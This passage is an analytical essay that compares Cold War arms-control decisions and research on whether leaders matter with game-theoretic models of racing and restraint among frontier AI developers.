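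In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara spent most of his time arguing that if the United States built a heavy ABM system, the Soviets would add enough missiles to cancel it out, whether it cost $4 billion or $400 billion. Then he announced that the United States would build a light system against China. He then warned of "a kind of mad momentum intrinsic to the development of all new nuclear weaponry", and of the pressure that would follow to expand the light system.

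Morton Halperin, who had worked in McNamara's Pentagon, traced this odd speech to bargaining inside the government in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (1972). He later built a book around the same puzzle, opening it with *The ABM Puzzle* (Brookings, 2006). He argues that the people involved wanted different things, so it is a mistake to look for a single national purpose behind the decision. The Joint Chiefs and Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted a large system against the Soviet Union. McNamara wanted none. Johnson wanted to avoid a break with either side, and with an election a year away he did not want Republicans to accuse him of leaving the country undefended. A small system let him avoid both, much as taking the smallest step had helped Truman get past the argument over the hydrogen bomb. The Chinese threat gave McNamara a reason to keep the system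 small.

The Chinese threat was a weak reason for building the system. The Chiefs and Russell immediately described the system as the beginning of a large one against the Soviets, and Johnson did not contradict them. The first construction looked the same as what a large system would have required. Critics quoted in Time's *The Missing Card* called the Chinese threat "just an excuse".

McNamara's concession was much worse than Kennedy's because it gave the Chiefs the first part of what McNamara was trying to prevent. Kennedy had given them other things they valued in return for ending atmospheric tests. Scientific advice could not help McNamara, because Johnson's trouble was with the Senate. Killian and his colleagues had been decisive in 1958 because Eisenhower already wanted to stop testing and needed an answer to the AEC.

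Missile defence shrank later for other reasons. People living near the proposed sites protested, and in March 1969 Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, redirected the system from cities to missile silos. *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s* attributes both presidents' choices to their domestic political needs. In 1972 the two superpowers signed a treaty limiting each to two sites. The National Security Archive credits Moscow with working hard to avoid an ABM race. That description fits the talks that led to this treaty better than the response Johnson got in 1967.

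### The missiles nobody stopped

McNamara responded to Soviet missile defence with the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The political scientist Ted Greenwood, in his 1975 study *Making the MIRV*, found that almost every office involved had its own reason to support it. The Air Force and Navy could hit more targets, the weapons designers had an interesting problem to work on, and McNamara could cite it when he turned down requests for more missiles. He was in effect making another concession, this time accepting more warheads in order to limit the number of missiles.

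The safeguards Kennedy accepted in 1963 to end one kind of nuclear testing also contributed to the next round of the arms race. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, said in 1971 that without the underground tests since the treaty, Poseidon and Minuteman III, the first two American missiles with MIRVs, might have been only "a fraction as effective" against defended targets. Walske was defending his own programme and may have exaggerated how much the tests helped.

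The best time to stop MIRVs was before the United States had finished testing them. Each side could watch the other's missile tests from a distance, but could not tell how many warheads a missile carried once it was in its silo. The United States began flight tests in August 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until November 1969. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons.

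That month the Nixon administration proposed a MIRV ban that required inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow had refused for years. The Soviets proposed a ban on making and deploying MIRVs but not on testing them, which would have let them catch up with American technology while the ban kept the United States from deploying its MIRVs. Neither government tried very hard to find a version the other might accept. The United States began deploying Minuteman III in June, and the SALT I agreements of 1972 did not limit MIRVs.

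The Soviets tested their own MIRVs in 1973 and soon put them on larger missiles that could carry more warheads than the American ones. By the end of the decade, many American strategists feared that these missiles could destroy the Minuteman force in its silos. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970. He expressed less regret in his memoirs, arguing that abandoning MIRVs and missile defence together would have given the Soviets an advantage.

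This case is limited evidence of how much latitude a leader has, because neither Nixon nor Kissinger seriously tried to stop MIRVs. We do not know what would have happened to a president who had. The Pentagon would have fought him, but he would have had 72 senators to point to and a lead of about five years. He would still have needed the Soviets to agree to a ban on testing, and they had little reason to agree while they were behind.

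### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) describes how Kissinger ran into Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist he knew, at an airport and asked for his views. Meselson had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against the weapons. The foundation credits Nixon, but the document list in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* opens with a request for an immediate review from Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, which made the opponents' case much easier to win.

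The review, which involved the Pentagon, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office, found little military use for biological weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may spread to the side that releases them, and the United States could deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons. Many poorer countries could also make biological weapons, so a nuclear power had an interest in discouraging everyone from trying. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some ability to retaliate in kind, but had little support. Nixon let the military keep its chemical weapons, its research on defence against germs, and the tear gas and herbicides it was using in Vietnam.

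The biological weapons Nixon gave up might have worked, but his armed forces had no pressing need for them. The United States had built up a large programme between 1942 and 1969, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes, and trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs could be effective across wide areas.

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviets then secretly expanded their programme. They set up a network of laboratories and factories called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drugs and vaccines business and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. The government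 in Moscow admitted the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States that year, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were hiding their work better.

### Do leaders give up only what their generals can spare?

| | What the leader wanted | Who stood in the way | What he conceded | What the Soviets did |
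|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–63 | Eisenhower and Kennedy wanted a complete ban | AEC, weapons laboratories, Joint Chiefs, conservative senators | Underground tests and the other safeguards | Joined the moratorium, broke it in 1961, signed the treaty in 1963 |
| Missile defence, 1967 | McNamara wanted none; Johnson wanted to avoid a fight | Joint Chiefs, Russell and his allies | A light system against China | Refused to discuss limits, then accepted them in 1972 |
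| MIRVs, 1968–72 | Nixon and Kissinger did not press for a ban | Pentagon and the armed services | Nothing, since deployment went ahead | Tested their own in 1973 and deployed them |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Nixon wanted to end them | Joint Chiefs, with little support | Chemical weapons and defensive research | Signed the convention and secretly expanded |

A sceptic will say that leaders give up only weapons their militaries do not want. Germ weapons fit this view well, as do MIRVs and missile defence, which the armed services wanted and got.

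The test ban is harder to explain this way, because the Joint Chiefs wanted to test in all environments and said so four months before the treaty. The sceptic can answer that they endorsed it in the end, once they had secured underground testing. But if agreeing in return for a concession proved that the military never wanted what it gave up, no case could refute the sceptic. A more accurate reading is that the Chiefs wanted atmospheric tests and gave them up in return for underground testing, a trade Kennedy thought worth offering.

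The moratorium is a stronger counterexample. For nearly three years the United States tested nothing, even underground, while the AEC and the Pentagon repeatedly asked to resume. Eisenhower overruled them without offering anything comparable to the safeguards in return. This was easier for him than for most leaders because he was a victorious general in his last term. It also helped that Bethe had told him the United States was ahead. The sceptic is at least right that Eisenhower was not asking his military to accept falling behind.

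How much a leader needs the rival's good faith depends on what he is giving up. Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons held up despite massive Soviet cheating because the United States was relying on its nuclear weapons anyway. A president who gives up something his armed forces value needs to know quickly if the other side cheats. Kennedy could be confident that he would know, since American instruments had detected the Soviet test of September 1961 almost as soon as it happened. Nixon would have had much the same assurance about MIRVs while they were still being flight-tested, but they were already deployed in silos by the time he signed SALT I.

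## Gorbachev and the research on whether leaders matter

Mikhail Gorbachev gave up more than any American president of the Cold War did, even though his country was falling behind. He became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in March 1985. On 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same.

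The Reagan administration refused to join Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't* reports that in March 1986 he promised to hold off only until the next American test. The Americans tested again that spring, but he extended the moratorium twice anyway. By December the United States had carried out 24 tests during the moratorium, according to a Soviet statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1986). The statement added that Moscow "cannot show unilateral restraint indefinitely". In an internal memo that month, Zaykov, Sokolov and other senior officials (1986) had already proposed resuming testing after the first American test of 1987, and the Soviets did so in February.

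The moratorium therefore failed the action test for American testing. Some in Washington doubted that stopping American tests was its real aim. The US government's foreign broadcast monitors thought Gorbachev had designed the August extension mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States (FBIS 1986). Gorbachev knew about the suspicion. The National Security Archive quotes him asking visiting congressmen "why not catch Gorbachev at his word" and test his intentions by accepting his offer.

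His next steps took more from the Soviet military. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846. Khrushchev had feared that inspectors would be spies, but the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) shows that in 1987 most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspections came from the Soviet side. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut half a million troops, and he asked for nothing in return.

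George H. W. Bush later tried the same approach. On 27 September 1991 he announced unilateral withdrawals of nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev had matched them by 5 October, as History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* recounts. Gorbachev had waited 18 months for a response from Reagan, but Bush got one in eight days because Gorbachev also wanted cuts.

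### Would another general secretary have done the same?

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that the economy left Soviet leaders little room. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960, and halved between 1975 and 1980. By the early 1980s defence took 15 to 20 per cent of national output, at least four times the American share. The country was also cut off from the multinational companies that were spreading new technology among its rivals. In 1987 it made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made more than eight million. Gorbachev told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, in October 1986 that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

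The timing of Gorbachev's decisions gives this account some support. He started by raising planned military spending and escalating the war in Afghanistan. He turned to unilateral troop cuts only in 1988, when his attempt to speed up growth had failed and the budget deficit was close to 9 per cent of output.

English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, replies that this account gives too little credit to the "new thinkers", the reformers led by Gorbachev who wanted to end the confrontation with the West. English accepts that economic decline was necessary for the reforms but denies that it was sufficient, since a declining power can also cut household consumption, threaten its neighbours or get by without major change. Archie Brown, in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996), emphasises Gorbachev himself, and has argued that none of the other plausible candidates for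 leader in 1985 would have taken the same course. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives much of the credit to networks of Soviet and Western scientists, including Rotblat's Pugwash movement, whose ideas on arms control Gorbachev adopted.

Evidence that would separate these explanations is hard to find. Gorbachev often told the Politburo that the country could not afford the arms race, but English points out that he may have said this because it was the best way to persuade conservatives. Brooks and Wohlforth therefore looked at officials who saw the same economic figures but did not share Gorbachev's ideas. If his ideas made the difference, hard-liners should have drawn different conclusions from those figures.

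Many of them did not. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, said in a later interview that the Soviet Union "simply lacked the power" to oppose the NATO countries. He said of the cut of half a million troops, "We even gave him the data." Hindsight may have coloured his account, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, said much the same at the time. According to US Secretary of State George Shultz, Akhromeev told him in December 1987 that the Soviet Union had made "such a lopsided deal on INF" because it was in trouble.

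However, going along with a policy is different from starting it. Brooks and Wohlforth concede that hard-liners had no need to take the lead, since others were already doing so, and that nobody will ever know how many of them really wanted to retreat. Soviet officials were also used to following the general secretary. Better evidence would be what Gorbachev's rivals for the job thought about military spending before March 1985, when he had no policy for them to go along with.

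The test moratorium is harder to explain by economics than the troop cuts are. It saved little money, and it began five months after Gorbachev took office, while he was still planning to raise military spending. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, describes an "inner moral repugnance" at nuclear weapons that may have kept Gorbachev from learning more about them than he needed to. A desire for good publicity might explain a six-month halt, but it explains less well why he continued the moratorium through 24 American tests.

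Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) reply to English in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* that their argument was about probabilities. They think some form of retreat was the most likely response to decline, and do not claim to explain every decision along the way. If so, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Another general secretary would probably have cut the military burden at some point, but it is much less clear that he would have done it by 1988 or offered such intrusive inspections. Gorbachev passes the actor test on the timing and generosity of the retreat, but perhaps not on whether the Soviet Union would retreat at all.

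Gorbachev also seems to have had the freedom to show restraint. He stayed in office until the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and Brooks and Wohlforth find that hard-liners who say they would have acted differently are mostly talking about the break-up of the country. It helped that he still had thousands of nuclear weapons. Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, argues that no explanation of these events works without those weapons. Nixon had been able to give up germ weapons for a similar reason.

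### What happens when leaders die

Robert Jervis, in *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* (2013), explains why such arguments rarely end. The actor test depends on what someone else would have done, which nobody can observe. Frank Harvey wrote a book arguing that Al Gore would probably have invaded Iraq if he had won the 2000 American election, contrary to what most people assume. Comparing a leader with his predecessor is not much better, because circumstances change too. Leaders also do not come to power at random. The Politburo may have chosen Gorbachev because its members already wanted change, in which case the same pressures led to both his selection and some of his policies.

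In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) got around part of this problem by studying national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths does not depend on the economy. They left out assassinations, which may have political causes. Their data covered 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and included 77 such deaths, 57 of which they could use.

For each death, they compared the country's average growth in the five years before with its average in the five years after. Growth always fluctuates, so some change was to be expected whoever was in charge. They therefore calculated

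J = the average, over all deaths, of (growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ²/5),

where σ² is the normal variance of that country's annual growth. The bottom of the fraction is the squared change that ordinary fluctuations would produce between two five-year averages. If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. Squaring matters because a successor may be better or worse than the leader who died, and the gains and losses would otherwise cancel out. In fact the average change was almost exactly zero.

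| | Deaths | J | Probability of a J this high if leaders made no difference | Implied effect on annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leaders | 57 | 1.31 | 6% | 1.5 percentage points |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 2% | 2.1 percentage points |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | 46% | None detectable |

The last column gives the difference in growth between an average leader and one who is a standard deviation better, which in a normal distribution means better than about 84 per cent of leaders. Jones and Olken calculated it by assuming that a leader's quality does not help predict his successor's. For all leaders, the typical variation in annual growth was 6 percentage points, so the effect is roughly 6 × √(0.31/5), or 1.5 points a year. This is very large, since a country that grows 1.5 points faster for 20 years ends up about a third richer than it would otherwise have been.

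The 6 per cent in the first row is not overwhelming evidence. But Jones and Olken also ranked the change at each death against changes in the same country in other years, and that test gave a probability of under 2 per cent. They found nothing unusual when they pretended the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, which is what we would expect if the deaths caused the changes.

It is risky to read too much into any single case, even when growth changed sharply after a leader's rule ended. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4 per cent a year. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate each leader's contribution separately and found that few had an effect they could distinguish from chance.

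The difference between autocrats and democrats suggests that institutions limit what a leader can do. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in the nine cases where the country had no political parties and undetectable in the 15 where parties existed. These groups are small, so the comparison is only suggestive. The Soviet Union had a powerful party, which would put Gorbachev in the group where Jones and Olken could not detect an effect.

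Their method combines Greenstein's two tests. It detects an effect on growth only if the successor behaves differently and the difference matters for growth. When it detects no effect, as in democracies, we cannot tell whether the leaders had no power or had a great deal and used it in the same way.

Jones and Olken's list contains no Soviet leaders, but Gorbachev owed his job to the kind of event they studied. Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko all died in office between November 1982 and March 1985. If Chernenko had been healthier, Gorbachev would not have been in charge in August 1985 and there might have been no test moratorium.

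### Who gets the job

Gautam Mukunda's *Indispensable* (2012) offers a theory of which leaders are likely to be unusual. Most organisations watch their candidates for years and weed out the odd ones, a process he calls filtration. Those who survive it tend to be competent and alike, so it matters little which of them gets the job. A leader who arrives from outside, or rises very quickly, has been through less filtration and may be much better or much worse than the alternatives. Mukunda found that historians rank American presidents with little experience of high office among both the best and the worst.

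Gorbachev is an awkward case for this theory. He had spent eight years running a region for the party and more than six in its national leadership, so his colleagues had plenty of time to assess him. Perhaps the filter worked, and he behaved like any other Politburo member until the economy forced him to change. His early increases in military spending fit that reading. But an ambitious Soviet official also had good reason to hide unorthodox opinions, and his colleagues could not screen him out for views they did not know he held.

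A leader's statements from before he had power can show what he believed. Elizabeth Saunders uses this evidence in *Leaders at War* (2011), a study of American military interventions. Kennedy thought that threats arose from how other countries were governed, whereas Eisenhower and Johnson worried more about how those countries behaved abroad. Saunders argues that these beliefs explain why Kennedy was keener to reform the countries in which he intervened. She traces the beliefs to the years before each man became president, so the pressures of office cannot have produced them.

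The same approach, applied to Gorbachev, gives Brooks and Wohlforth some support. In a speech in December 1984, three months before he took power, he said that only "an intensive acceleration of the economy" would keep the Soviet Union a great power. So he was worried about decline from the start. We would need to know whether he was equally worried about nuclear weapons at that point, or became so after he had to take responsibility for them.

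### How much chief executives matter

Management researchers have had a similar argument about companies. Some held that markets decide which firms survive whatever their managers do, and others that managers choose their firms' course. Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein proposed in 1987 that both could be right, because some chief executives have much more discretion than others. By discretion they meant latitude of action, which they traced to three sources:

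- The environment gives a chief executive more discretion when demand is growing and products differ, and less when regulators or a few big customers can dictate terms.
- The organisation gives her less when it is large, old and set in its ways, or when the board and investors keep a tight hold.
- The person matters because some chief executives see options that others miss, and have the political skill to get them accepted.

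The last of these is easy to overlook. Truman had the authority to offer Stalin a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, but it made no difference because he never considered offering one.

Other researchers have tried to measure how much a company's performance depends on who runs it. In the classic study, published in 1972, Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor followed 167 large American companies for 20 years. They estimated how much of the variation in results they could attribute to the year, the industry and the company, and then how much of the remainder they could attribute to the person in charge. This "CEO effect" came to about 15 per cent of the variation in profit margins and a smaller share of the variation in sales. Later studies often found larger effects.

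Markus Fitza objected in 2014 that much of the CEO effect may be luck. Even if a company's profits were completely random, some of its chief executives would have better years than others. If five of them served four years each, a researcher who credited each with the average result of their term would find, on average, that the choice of chief executive "explains" 4/19, or 21 per cent, of the variation in profits, even though none of them made any difference. Shorter terms would make this false effect larger. Fitza concluded that most of the measured effect was hard to tell apart from chance.

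Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that the effect is still well above chance when measured with a statistical method better suited to the problem, and Fitza disagreed again. His basic warning is still right, and Jones and Olken's study addresses it better than the early company studies did, because it tested whether growth changed more than it usually does. In a 1985 study of executives' sudden deaths, Bruce Johnson and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise when the executive had founded the company. The rise reflects what investors expected, which may differ from what the founder had been contributing.

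### Five companies and their heads

Such a study of the leading AI developers would be useful, but there are too few of them and their heads rarely change. Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta since 2004, Hassabis has run DeepMind since 2010, and Amodei has run Anthropic since 2021. Altman has run OpenAI since 2019, apart from a few days in 2023, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. If a company has had only one head, no statistical method can separate that person's influence from everything else about the company.

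The outcome is also difficult to measure. Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in armed conflict after leaders died, but they warned that wars may be too rare for their method to detect an effect. A catastrophic AI accident would be rarer still. Smaller accidents are more common, but a company that goes two years without one may be careful or just lucky, the same problem Fitza raised. AI companies also respond to each other. Jones and Olken could reasonably assume that a leader's death in Guinea had little effect on growth in Iceland, but a delay at one AI company may change what the others do within weeks.

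Some methods for studying individual cases are more promising. Brooks and Wohlforth compared hard-liners and reformers who faced the same economic pressure. The heads of AI companies face much the same competition, but some worry far more about catastrophe than others. If the more worried ones don't test their models longer or release them later than the others, competition is probably the better explanation of their decisions. If they behave differently, their beliefs matter. It would also help to follow Saunders and use what leaders wrote before they ran companies as evidence of their beliefs. Altman's 2015 warning, for example, came before OpenAI had anything to sell.

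This comparison has a weakness. Founders avoid the filtration of a long corporate career, but they still need investors, who may give billions of dollars only to people who are willing to race. The worried people who run AI companies would then be more willing to race than most worried people, and we could learn little from their behaviour about what a more cautious person could have done in the same post.

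If Mukunda is right, founders should differ from one another more than career managers do. Jones and Olken's results for autocrats suggest the same, at least for founders whom no board can easily dismiss, though the analogy between countries and companies is loose. Neither finding implies that founders will use their extra freedom to be more cautious. Mao and Deng Xiaoping both had a great deal of freedom to act, and China's economy did far better under Deng.

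## Models of the AI race and the caution a front-runner can afford, 2013–2026

Researchers have mostly used mathematical models, not statistics, to work out how much caution an AI race allows. One of the simplest appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. A journal version of the paper followed in 2016.

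### The lead divided by enmity

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If it works, the winning team gets a payoff of 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

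Suppose two teams each know the other's capability. The front-runner's lead is measured in capability, not time, and a lead of 1 equals the advantage a team gets by dropping every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues give the front-runner's safety level without the derivation, which is short. Suppose the front-runner chooses safety level s.

1. The follower can overtake her only with a safety level below s − lead. If it goes just below, its AI works with a probability of almost s − lead, and that is also its payoff.
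2. If the follower stands aside, the front-runner's AI works with probability s, and the follower gets s × (1 − e).
3. Overtaking therefore pays if s − lead is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead ÷ e.

So the highest safety level the front-runner can choose without being overtaken is her lead divided by enmity, capped at 1, as in the paper's formula. A lower level would risk a disaster for no benefit.

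If the front-runner has a lead of 0.2 and enmity is 1, her safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4 with the same lead, her safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. To be completely safe, she would need a lead of 1 in the first case but only 0.4 in the second.

The leader's room for caution therefore depends on the follower's enmity, meaning how much it minds losing to her, as well as on her lead. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the steps above use only the follower's. A leader who wants more room can try to get further ahead or make losing less painful for her rivals. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. This has the advantage that nobody has to speed up.

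None of these teams is reckless. Each treats a disaster as a total loss, and cuts its precautions anyway.

In the full model, capabilities are random and lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than taking risks. The teams may know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's, including their own. With µ at 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

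| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. When every team's capability is public, this is because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than the two teams in a two-team race. One exception is when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

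In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead, while a team without that knowledge has no particular rival to beat. Armstrong and colleagues say in their summary that the danger grows the more teams know, but this doesn't always follow from their formulas. At an enmity of 0.5, teams in the table are safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

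### When rivals can respond to each other

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) come to nearly the opposite conclusion about information in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each can react to the other. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a steady speed g that is slower than racing. Keeping to this threshold is called pacing. Whenever the more advanced firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

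A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the risk of disaster per unit of time is lower than this difference in growth, racing is worth more to each firm than pacing together, and no agreement to pace will last.

A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)α. If the risk exceeds even this loss, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, because while it is ahead, its own speed determines whether anyone is in danger. If the risk is between the two losses, the firms are in an assurance game, and each will slow down if it expects the other to.

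Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with a risk equivalent to a constant 0.9 and with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the two values at 0.5 and 1. The leader starts on the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival who will race whatever she does. She earns a discounted profit of 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up. A leader who cares only about profit will therefore race, but slowing down would reduce her profit by just 1.5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a safety-focused leader who can survive a slightly worse year may be able to afford to slow down alone, even if a company that maximises profit cannot. Fudenberg and Koh also note that firms would find it easier to pace if they counted society's losses as well as their own.

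Patience and faster progress on safety make pacing easier to sustain. Pacing is much harder to start late. A leader far above the threshold will never stop racing, because the models she has already built stay dangerous during a pause and safety research would take too long to catch up.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Suppose firms see each other's models only when they are deployed, six months after they are built. A firm could then race secretly for six months before its rival found out. If safety advances at half of racing speed, that firm would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. When the risk is between the two values, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten it by admitting embedded evaluators, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. If only one firm admits them, though, its rivals learn that it is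 keeping its word, but it still doesn't know whether they are keeping theirs.

The two papers disagree because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a safety level only once. They can learn how close a rival is, but not whether it has broken a promise while there is still time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that developers can respond to each other is more realistic. But a company that opens its records may also reveal that its lead is small, which could make everyone less careful for the reason given in the older model.

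### How much one company can achieve

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how the number of competitors affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at least as good as the most capable humans at every kind of mental work. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Presumably each would prefer that nobody built AGI, but staying out would not protect it from a disaster caused by a rival's AGI. Mergers, limits on resources and commitment devices each help only in some circumstances.

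In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the speed of AI development comes from rivalry. In the paper's model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. When the labs race, they devote 50 per cent, finish the period in 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A shared rule set in the labs' joint interest would cut the share to 0.06 per cent, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. The share under racing would be 11 per cent with two labs and 95 per cent with four.

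These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes many of the other inputs.

To separate the causes, Gan asks how much safer an extra month of delay must make the world before a lab will accept it. The measure is accumulated hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks. Under the common rule, the labs accept a month of delay if it cuts this by 0.25 points, which is their cost of waiting. A racing lab demands 8.3 points:

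- 0.25 points cover the cost of waiting.
- Another 0.5 arise because the lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, since its two rivals bear the rest.
- The remaining 7.5 arise because each month of delay reduces its chance of winning a commercial prize.

The apparent finding that competition for the prize accounts for nine-tenths of the pressure is largely built into the calculation, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at 50 per cent. The calculation does show that impatience and disregard for others can't explain why labs would go so fast at a 75 per cent risk. Competition could explain it, but so could lab heads' belief that the risk is much lower.

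The split also depends on which cause Gan removes first. If the labs stopped competing for the prize but still ignored the danger they posed to each other, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. If they counted all the danger from their own research but still competed, it would fall to 33 per cent. Averaged over both orders, competition explains 65 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, or 44 per cent when Gan starts from a 25 per cent risk.

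If the risk from AI is below about 12 per cent, labs would move this fast even if coming first were worth nothing. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. A chief executive who shares that estimate may blame her rivals for a pace she would have chosen anyway. The claim that rivals force a leader to race is therefore most plausible when the leader thinks AI is very dangerous.

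Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three labs slows down alone. The last column of the table, calculated here from Gan's formulas, shows that lab's approximate chance of winning the prize.

| Cautious lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Chance of catastrophe | Cautious lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 19% |
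| 5% | 44% | 65% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 1% |

In the last row, one lab's restraint cuts the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which is a great deal by the action test. Gan concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because it brings only 27 per cent of the benefit, but that is nearly a proportionate share for one lab out of three. Most of the reduction follows from Gan's assumption that each lab's own systems carry a third of the danger, since about 14 of the 18 points would remain if the rivals did not react at all. If most of the danger came from whichever lab was ahead, a lab that dropped back would achieve much less.

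Surely no leader could choose the last row. Her company would finish about four years behind its rivals, and her investors would replace her long before then. The 10 per cent row is more realistic. The lab finishes about ten months late and keeps a one in five chance of the prize, while the chance of catastrophe falls by seven percentage points. Whether she could keep her job on those terms depends on her board and investors, which Gan leaves out. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord of September 2026 and finds that the Accord would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

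### What players do when they fall behind

All these models assume that people calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually play. Participants were matched in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a one in five chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average.

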